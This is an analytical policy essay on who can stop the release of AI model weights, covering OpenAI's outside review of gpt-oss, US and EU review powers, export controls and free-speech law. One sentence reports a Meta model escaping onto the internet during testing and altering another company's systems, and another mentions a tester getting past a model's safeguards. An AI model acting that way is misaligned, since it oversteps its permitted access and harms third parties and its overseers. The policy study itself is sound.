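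According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It gave the model more practice at debugging laboratory procedures and added a new test whose questions the model could not have seen. It also replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from genuine failures. OpenAI published its reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations.

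| What the reviewers wanted | Why OpenAI declined |
|---|---|
| Give the model several attempts at every test and use the best | It had partly run such experiments elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA, a test of fixing laboratory procedures, to set danger thresholds, because it covers the real risk imperfectly | The test gave a safety signal that the others did not, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
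| Estimate how much an open model adds by answering what closed models refuse | Closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little |

These are reasonable technical answers, and the second refusal kept a safety test in place. The model card gives no reasons for the eight less urgent refusals. METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, reports that OpenAI explained its refusals directly to the reviewers.

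As with Meta's replies to its Oversight Board, the adoption rate depends on who is counting. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for rating a model as High, which OpenAI listed as done but METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders could check how OpenAI had tested the model but not what score would have counted as dangerous.

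#### What the reviewers could not say

OpenAI limited METR's review to changes that would improve the company's tests for catastrophic risk and that the company could make within 14 working days. An earlier version of OpenAI's instructions had also invited advice on safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model for legitimate work and then publish the result.

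METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI made it remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published version. METR's account appeared on 23 October, 11 weeks after the weights became publicly available, so a warning in it could have influenced OpenAI's next release but not this one.

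*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar arrangements across the industry, in which developers usually give outside assessors confidential access under individually negotiated contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached the High level. OpenAI's rules gave its leadership the final decision. Wallace and colleagues write only that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". OpenAI was at most required to consult the outside reviewers, and only on the method, but they improved the evidence on which it based its decision. Because that evidence favored release, the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if the tests had gone badly.

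In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists who would work closely with its teams. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, calls it an advisory group.

### Other developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects directors to its board but does not rule on releases. Trustees who objected to a release could later elect different directors, who could replace the chief executive. This may influence the company's behavior over several years, but it is too slow to stop a particular release.

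According to Zhang, Anthropic nevertheless decided in 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the general public because of cybersecurity concerns. Zhang treats this as an example of safety policies that commit developers to certain measures once a model passes a threshold, but cautions that these policies are largely untested and may not hold under pressure. The decision shows that a developer can follow its own rules even when it has to give something up. But Anthropic could still offer the model to selected users, which made restraint easier than it would be for a company whose business is publishing weights.

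In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the promise but say it falls short of bank supervision, which Amodei had offered as a model. Banks cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with them, and a supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders. An evaluator who can only look and publish lacks both that independence and those powers. Evaluators with employee access might at least have seen the warning signs at OpenAI in June, which a committee of part-time directors was unlikely to see.

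Google DeepMind and Meta also keep the decision inside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case before a model with dangerous capabilities goes on general release. Meta's 2025 framework leaves that decision to company leaders. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the leading laboratories had described who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI's committee is a partial exception because it belongs to a separate nonprofit, but most of its members also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

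Developers that mainly publish weights have not given outsiders the release decision either. DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve its stronger models, but most members are company staff. The open-weight framework that Z.AI helped write sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of green-zone models, should restrict access to yellow-zone models or release them in stages, and should suspend the release of red-zone models and evaluate them again.

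Tse and colleagues let the developer decide which zone a model belongs in. They ask for more caution with open-weight models than with closed ones, because a capability that is tolerable behind a company's filters may be too dangerous in a model anyone can modify. They say developers should test what a skilled attacker could get from the weights, and auditors should have full access to the weights. For a model more capable than the best closed ones, they also call for an outside audit. They give the auditor no power to refuse a release, so a developer that disagreed with the audit could still publish.

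### Is an unused power to stop only a claim?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested that power. They ask every developer to name the person who makes each major decision, give the date the arrangement began, and provide a figure that others can check. They also want a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, and they think a company that has never stopped anything should say so openly.

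By this standard, some evidence supports OpenAI's account of its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has a named chair and known founding dates, and Kolter testified under oath about two formal requests it made. But the company has not identified the models involved or explained the reasons for the requests, and no independent observer has confirmed what happened. Kolter called them requests, and nobody resisted them, so it remains unknown whether the committee could stop a release that the company's leaders badly wanted.

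Rosenbacke and colleagues are right about evidence, because outsiders have no reason to trust a power they have never seen used. They go too far if they mean that an unused power has no effect. Scientists often revise a risky plan before a biosafety committee votes on it, and engineers may likewise fix a model because they expect the board committee to object. If a committee never refuses anything, people may be holding back bad cases because they expect a refusal, or they may not take the committee seriously. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly accept this when they warn against using the number of stops as a score.

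A developer could test its committee's power to block a release without waiting for a dangerous model. The committee could order a hold during a rehearsal, with an outsider watching, and check that nobody at the company could upload the weights without the committee's approval. For open-weight releases, this would be more useful than rehearsing a shutdown, since the only chance to intervene is before the upload.

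Under the paper's broader proposal, a laboratory would first publish a map of who can stop a system and who can override them, and keep a record of its decisions. Later, a contract would place a supervisor inside each laboratory with the power to halt listed actions, including the release of a model above a stated capability level. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor. Legislation would eventually make the arrangement permanent.

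Before an open model is released, a company usually has sole control of the weights, and a supervisor inside that company could refuse to release them. Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that this kind of supervision would work for open models because there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside once the weights are public. They are right about the period after release. Supervision is also harder when the developer is a loose community of volunteers, or someone who modifies a published model and uploads the result.

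### The companies' case for keeping the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some in the industry would rather get the engineering right inside the companies and have independent evaluators ask questions, much as financial auditors check a company's accounts without running the business. The company's staff know the model best and can act on a problem quickly, and some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish.

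Brundage and colleagues want much stronger outside audits but agree that some information must stay confidential. They propose that auditors see it under secure conditions and publish a summary, while the company's board receives the full report. Such reports would help OpenAI's committee a great deal by giving its members evidence that the company's managers had not prepared. The committee would still make the decision, and the auditors would not need a veto.

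Companies can also point to their recent behavior. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and offering models to selected partners first, though neither was stopping. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its own researchers' concerns. These decisions show that a company can restrain itself. But OpenAI made its decisions after an embarrassing security failure, when delay also protected its reputation, and it could release the model later with better safeguards. A company that stands to gain from publishing weights has to be more confident before it releases them, because it cannot add safeguards afterwards.

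The companies' best argument against binding outside authority is competition. A laboratory that lets an outsider stop its releases may lose its place at the frontier while rivals publish equally dangerous models, leaving the public no safer. Amodei has argued that democratic countries can slow down only so far because they feel a need to stay ahead of China. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a binding stop would penalize the first company to adopt it, and suggest that contracts for one take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. Even then, a single developer outside the agreement could publish the weights of a comparable model, and nobody could withdraw them.

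## Government review of AI models before release

A government can make rules for every AI developer within its jurisdiction, whereas a contract among laboratories binds only those that sign it. In 2026 the United States and the European Union both began to exercise or acquire such powers over advanced models, but neither has given an expert panel the power to stop a release. American officials decide without a panel. In the European Union, a panel of scientists can formally warn the regulator, but the regulator does not have to act on the warning.

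### The voluntary American review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review process for such models.

The agencies had to develop a classified way of testing what a model can do in cyberattacks, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorizes a mandatory license or permit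 for publishing or releasing a model.

The order's review process is weaker than mandatory consultation, because developers do not have to submit anything and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the threshold, because the criteria are secret and nobody outside government could comment on them.

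The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

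The framework leaves out open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them once they are released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same from three people familiar with the policy. The framework's text was still not public in mid-October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* about it.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. They argued that open models promote competition. MacCarthy agrees and opposes a general ban, but thinks the exemption goes too far. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of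 the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same tests.

The usual defense of the exemption is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, though a closed model's developer can still respond. A better reply is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, since an attacker would use that version. The result would help determine whether to publish the model at all.

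### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any license requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

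The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find.

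No independent panel settled the question. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the failure was the lack of any trusted, standard process for evaluating the claim. That seems right whichever side had the better evidence. A technical panel could have examined the flaw over a weekend, even if the decision stayed with the commerce secretary.

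The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license. It had used such letters before, mainly to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The legal basis is doubtful. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the technology, because the weights and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs (distillation), but its earlier rules did not count potential access alone as a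 release. The regulation Commerce cited also concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, but the letter covered every foreign national.

An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the export restrictions a week later (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They had lasted 18 days, so a court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

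### Why critics call it licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary review into a license, and that the export order was an implicit threat to any company that declined to cooperate.

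The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports much of its argument. OpenAI followed a request it had no legal duty to follow, two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best models. Still, the evidence is only one order and one request, both concerning closed models, and OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with officials for other reasons. The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that secrecy could let a president favor one company's models over another's without anyone outside knowing the reason.

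That complaint has some basis in this case. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The unpublished framework also gives large developers an advantage, because its first readers were mostly big companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right wants it published. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) found that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public.

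### Export controls on published weights

Rozenshtein considers model weights the natural target for export controls because they are the technology itself. The government has controlled them only once, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control category for them in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

The Diffusion Rule did not cover published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this gap. A company would have needed a license to send secret weights to some countries, but not to post the same file for the whole world. The general export regulations contain a similar exception for published software. The exception protects free access to information, and controlling something everyone already has would achieve little. However, it also means that publication, which is irreversible, needs no license. The Dutch government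 avoided this problem in 2012 by treating sending the bird flu manuscript abroad for publication as an export.

Officials have other ways to act against foreign open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration has considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access to them without a license. It has also considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. These measures would make a published model harder to get in the United States but would not stop people elsewhere from using it.

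### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these arrangements that gives independent scientists a formal role. Under Article 68, the European Commission, the EU's executive, selects a panel of experts for their knowledge and their independence from AI developers. Members may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members.

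The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. It may do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's "systemic risk" category. A model falls into that category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

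| Article | Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel | Send a reasoned alert to the AI Office |
| 91 | The Commission | Demand documents and information from the developer |
| 92 | The AI Office | Evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code, and appoint panel members to help |
| 93 | The Commission | Request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
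| 101 | The Commission | Fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined. The Commission's decision is therefore binding, subject to review by the EU's courts, while the panel's alert is advice. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to act or publish reasons for ignoring the warning. The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence, because it cannot compel a developer to hand over information. It can ask the Commission to do so, but the Commission may decline.

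An alert still lets a group of outsiders put a model on the regulator's agenda, which neither the American framework nor the FDA's committee system allows.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and its enforcement powers, including the alerts, took effect a year later. The Act requires no approval before release, but a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. Developers may learn this before training ends, so the AI Office could know about a large open model before its weights are public. But Article 93 is written for models on the market, and it is uncertain whether the Commission could use it to stop a first release.

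#### How the open-source exemption works

Under Article 53, developers of some open models do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on them. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

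The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission can also put a model in this category after an alert from the panel, even if its training used less computing than the threshold. An alert could therefore end an open model's exemption, which may be the panel's most useful influence over open weights. By contrast, the American framework excludes open models from review however capable they are.

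### What can a recall do to published weights?

The AI Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and withdrawal as preventing it from being made available further along the supply chain. Both ideas come from laws about physical products. The Act defines the terms for AI systems, but Article 93 applies them to models.

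A developer can obey either order for a closed model by shutting off access, but for an open model it can only take down its own copy and ask others to do the same, which did not stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from circulating.

A recall could still reduce ordinary use of a model. MacCarthy argues that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a government can regulate. A hospital or bank would probably stop using a model that regulators had condemned. MacCarthy compares a recall to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

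The comparison works for widespread, careless misuse. It is weaker for the danger that most worries biosecurity experts, in which one determined group needs only one copy of the weights. Only a decision before publication helps against that danger, but the Commission's clearest powers begin after publication.

### Are weights speech?

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The best-known precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department required an export license and refused to grant one. Bernstein sued, and the district court ruled that both the paper and the source code were speech, as Lawfare recounts. An appeal court agreed about the source code in 1999 but then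 decided to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the appeal court's ruling binds no later court.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that weights are probably not protected. Programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody discusses a model's individual parameters. Weights instruct a machine, and Mark and Scher compare them to object code, which a computer executes and people cannot easily read. They think training algorithms have a much better claim to protection, because engineers write and exchange them as ideas.

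Other rulings also take into account what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as partly expressive but still upheld an order against posting it. In February 2026 another federal appeals court, ruling on files for 3D-printed guns, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code and that courts must examine the facts of each case. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* concludes that the government may restrict model weights because of the dangerous things they make possible, since weights generally express nothing.

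The opposing argument, also published by Lawfare, is that a language model is a model of expression itself and so has a claim to be treated as pure speech. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher concede part of this. They expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model as an extension of the user's own speech, and they acknowledge that a model's function may be hard to separate from its expression.

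Bernstein's case depended on his being a scientist who wanted colleagues to study his work, and many researchers publish weights for the same reason. A court might protect a university's small model but not a company's commercial one, even though the files look alike. The argument that weights are functional seems the better one for models with dangerous capabilities, but nobody can be confident how the Supreme Court would rule.

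### Licensing as a prior restraint

If weights are speech, it matters whether the government bans their release in advance or punishes it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to advance bans, called prior restraints, because the public never sees what an official suppressed. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing them as the main purpose of the guarantee of a free press.

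A licensing law is a prior restraint because the developer may not publish until an official agrees. An official who dislikes the developer can refuse on vague grounds or not answer. Mark and Scher call this kind of restraint administrative and distinguish it from a direct ban on particular information, such as a law classifying AI research. Courts uphold a direct ban only if publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They accept a licensing system more readily if its procedure protects the applicant.

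The Supreme Court set out much of that procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Applied to weights, the safeguards would be these:

- The law must state clear standards, such as a measured capability, that limit the official's discretion.
- The official must decide by a short, fixed deadline.
- A court must be able to review a refusal quickly.
- The government must prove that publication should be stopped.

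The June letter to Anthropic had none of these safeguards. The classified NSA threshold would fail the requirement for clear standards if it became a condition of publishing.

The safeguards would also limit what an expert panel could do. If the official must decide or go to court within a fixed time, a panel without enough members to vote could not hold up a release indefinitely. That conflicts with the safer default for an irreversible decision, which is to release nothing until the panel has spoken. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring the official to ask a judge for a short extension.

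The burden of proof is the harder problem. Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before release, so the developer would lose when the evidence is unclear, whereas the government would lose under the free-speech safeguard. Many cases will be unclear because existing tests cannot prove a model safe. Because a release is permanent, it would help the government prove that the harm was irreparable, but the government would still have to show that the harm was direct and immediate, even when it depended on what an unknown person later did with the file.

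Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build these safeguards into any licensing law regardless. This is sensible advice. The regulator would lose some marginal cases because of the safeguards, but without them it could lose every case if a court decided that weights were speech. The safeguards also answer some of the complaints about favoritism, so they would be worth having even if the First Amendment did not apply.

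Congress would have to pass a law to make vetting of AI models mandatory. Mark and Scher argue that agencies need new legislation for a power this large, and a Lawfare podcast with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, covered why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting. If the law let a panel's members decide whether a model could be released, it would also have to comply with the Appointments Clause.

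### Proposals for mandatory powers

In June, days before the Commerce letter arrived, Dario Amodei called for the government to have power to block a model's deployment if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he went further and proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

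Under this plan, the experts assess and a public authority decides, so the experts' role would remain advisory. A power over training would apply to a future open model before it had weights to publish, but it would share the weakness of reviewing flu research at the funding stage, before anyone knows the results.

Members of Congress have introduced several bills. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors include Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to build a way to shut down their AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would cause a disaster. Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model could remove the switch. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause all advanced AI development and ban some kinds of system,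 Reason reported in November.

The Center for American Progress prefers a temporary power to restrict a model, in effect a hold. The power would cover open weights and come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly an override by Congress. A hold suits a first release because it gives reviewers time without making a permanent decision. A temporary power would be less useful after the weights were released.

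#### Regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large laboratories can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would also gain if the law kept rivals from giving comparable ones away.

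That is a reason to examine the thresholds closely, but it does not show that the plan is wrong. Amodei's proposals would restrict Anthropic's own training, and a rule that applied only above a high level of capability would not affect most small developers. The present framework is more vulnerable to capture than a published statute would be, because secrecy makes capture easier. However, its exemption for open models does protect smaller companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

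#### Developers beyond reach

A license requirement in one country does not bind a laboratory in another. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive license in the week Commerce shut off Anthropic's models, and that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer calls the Chinese models comparable but does not claim they matched Mythos. It concludes that export controls can provide extra time, which has some value. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is more critical and favors abandoning controls that miss their aims while imposing serious costs.

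MacCarthy proposes making safety review a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, and negotiating with China over specific shared dangers such as biological weapons. The condition would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to submit to review, but it would not bind a company willing to release its models only outside the United States.

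China's government could bind such a company. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions might keep some dangerous weights from the public, but the officials choosing which models to restrict would answer to the Chinese state and could be protecting a commercial advantage as much as public safety.

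## What the cases show about authority over weight releases

Only the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss are known to have worked on an actual release of model weights. The other panels are analogies, and the table compares them on the points that would matter to a panel reviewing a weight release.

| Panel | Trigger | Legal force | Who can override | Published reasons | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
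| US reactor safety committee | Every application for a new commercial reactor, by statute | Mandatory consultation | The Commission, in either direction | The committee's letters and the staff's replies | About 85% in full in fiscal 2023, by its own count |
| Biosafety committees | Categories of experiment that NIH defines | Binding approval before work starts | No stated override; some universities have a one-way override | Minutes, online since June 2025 | Not measured |
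| US biosecurity board (bird flu) | A government request | Advice | Authors and journals could ignore it | Findings, without the secret evidence | Followed both times |
| FDA drug committees | The FDA's choice | Advice | FDA leaders, in either direction | Public votes and explanations | 88% of drug votes, 2010–2021 |
| Preventive Services Task Force | Its own choice of topic | A and B grades bind insurers | The health secretary, who can block a grade | Yes, after public comment on a draft | Not measured |
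| Immunization committee | A new vaccine or a change to the schedule | Binds insurers once the CDC director adopts the vote | The CDC director | Public votes | Not measured |
| Oversight Board, rulings | An appeal that the Board accepts | Binding on the post | Meta, only if compliance could break the law | Yes | All, by the Board's account |
| Oversight Board, recommendations | The Board's choice or Meta's question | Comply or explain | Meta | Yes, on both sides | 75%, by a generous count |
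| OpenAI's safety committee | Safety and security decisions, a term OpenAI has not explained | Hold with no fixed end | No stated override | No | Two formal requests for delay, neither resisted |
| Outside reviewers of gpt-oss | OpenAI's invitation | Advice on test methods | OpenAI | In part | 11 of 22 recommendations |
| EU scientific panel | Its own suspicion of a serious risk | Formal alert | The Commission, which need not act | The Commission need not explain inaction | Not measured |

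Ranking the panels by adoption rate would be a mistake because the rates count such different things. The FDA's figure is the most informative because Daval and colleagues separated votes for approval from votes against, and found that the agency followed the favorable ones far more reliably. A decider that already wanted to go ahead gives up nothing by following a favorable opinion, so for model weights the useful number would be how often the decider follows advice against release.

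### Legitimacy

Biosafety committees have some of the strongest powers in the table, and those powers are easy to justify because the committees only check whether containment meets NIH's rules. The Task Force's power is harder to justify because its grades require others to spend money.

A legislature could give a release panel a question as narrow as the biosafety committees' or a much broader one. Tse and colleagues divide the judgment about an open model into four parts: where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do once somebody has modified it, and how much harm society can absorb. The same model could therefore be tolerable in a country whose DNA suppliers screen every order but not in one whose suppliers don't. Since experts have no special claim to decide how much harm is tolerable, it would be natural for an elected body to set the limit and for the panel to decide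 whether a model exceeds it. This is harder to do if the panel makes one overall judgment across all four parts, as Tse and colleagues recommend, instead of testing each separately. An overall judgment is probably the more accurate way to assess risk, but a developer could not predict the result and a court could not easily check it. A workable compromise would make the panel's decisions binding only on what it can measure, such as a model's score on a stated test after hostile fine-tuning. The panel would then give advice on society's ability to cope to whoever sets the maximum score.

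Expertise also carries less weight when the body under review picked the experts. The NRC appoints the reactor committee, the FDA fills half the seats at its meetings with temporary members, and a health secretary replaced the whole immunization committee in a week. The Oversight Board's members are better protected, since the trustees can dismiss them only for misconduct. A release panel would need the same protection whether its decisions were binding or advisory.

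### Accountability

Neither binding nor advisory panels guarantee accountability. No FDA official is known to have lost a job over aducanumab, and Meta can point to the Oversight Board's ruling whenever it restores a post. The biosafety rules handle accountability better than most, because the penalty for breaking them falls on the university, which can discipline its own scientists.

Blame would be hard to assign for published weights, since harm would probably come months after the release, from somebody who had altered the model. Some techniques can trace an altered copy back to the original model, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person can defeat them. The harm from a needless refusal is even harder to trace.

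It would therefore be fairer to judge people by what they knew and wrote down at the time than by what happened later, and the reactor committee's 1956 report meets that standard.

Few developers leave a record that would allow such a judgment. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI cleared gpt-oss by comparing it with a shifting baseline, under its own framework and without outside oversight. But OpenAI did publish its tests. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations, so outsiders had to take the companies' word that the models were safe.

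### Override

An agency's leaders can override their staff in the advisers' favor. In 2000 the NRC's staff wanted to drop a rule requiring plant owners to update their inspection and testing programs every ten years. The reactor committee objected, and the commissioners kept the rule (Larkins 2001, *Self-Assessment of ACRS and ACNW Performance*). The commissioners had both arguments and had to choose between them openly.

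Officials have weakened panels more through less visible overrides than by rejecting their opinions on particular cases. The NRC shortened the list of matters its committee reviews, the FDA went nine months without holding a committee meeting on a drug application, and the White House framework left out open models. A release panel with a carefully written override clause would still be weak if the developer or a minister could decide which models it reviews or leave its seats empty.

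### Four designs for a release panel

#### Published advice

In the weakest design, the panel examines a model and publishes its opinion, and the developer decides whether to release the model. Only the developer can be blamed for the release. It can avoid the panel by not submitting the model, or it can limit what the reviewers may look at, as OpenAI did with METR. If the panel is slow, the release goes ahead without its opinion. A mistaken objection somewhat embarrasses the developer, while a mistaken approval gives it a good excuse for the release.

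Advice has more effect when someone else can act on it, as hospitals and insurers did with aducanumab. For model weights, the nearest equivalents are the platforms that host them. Tse and colleagues point out that once a developer gives up control, platforms and the companies that deploy the model are the main parties left who can check customers' identities or monitor use. They also cite evidence that restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

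Governments can also pressure companies to follow advice that is voluntary on paper, for instance by restricting a model that skipped clearance. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) describes this as a danger of the American review. The threat works on a company selling access to a closed model but is much weaker against one that has already published its weights. Voluntary schemes backed by such threats therefore work worst for the models that nobody can recall.

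#### Comply or explain with a named decider

Under this design, a named person at the developer must follow the panel's opinion or publish reasons for rejecting it before the weights go online. The public can then blame that person by name, which it cannot do for most releases today. Meta once took 71 days to answer the Oversight Board, a delay that matters little for a policy Meta can change later. But a reply published after the weights were public would be useless for that release, so the reasons should come out some weeks before the release, while a regulator or court could still act.

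A developer could satisfy the rule with vague reasons, or have a junior manager sign them. To prevent this, the rules could require that the decider have the power to stop the release and that the reasons answer each of the panel's findings. Meta has repeatedly marked recommendations "complete" without meeting the Board's own test, which shows why the panel, rather than the developer, should judge whether a finding has been answered.

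If the panel is late, the decider could go ahead after a deadline but would have to sign a statement that the review was unfinished. A mistaken objection does little damage, because the decider can explain what is wrong with it. The greater risk is that the panel mistakenly approves a release, since a decider who agrees with the panel does not have to give reasons. Requiring written reasons for every release above a certain capability would fix this with little extra work.

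#### A binding hold of fixed length

Here the panel can delay a release once, for perhaps 90 days, after which the developer may publish. The panel is responsible for the delay, and the developer is responsible for whatever it does afterwards. If the panel is wrong to object, the public gets a useful model three months late.

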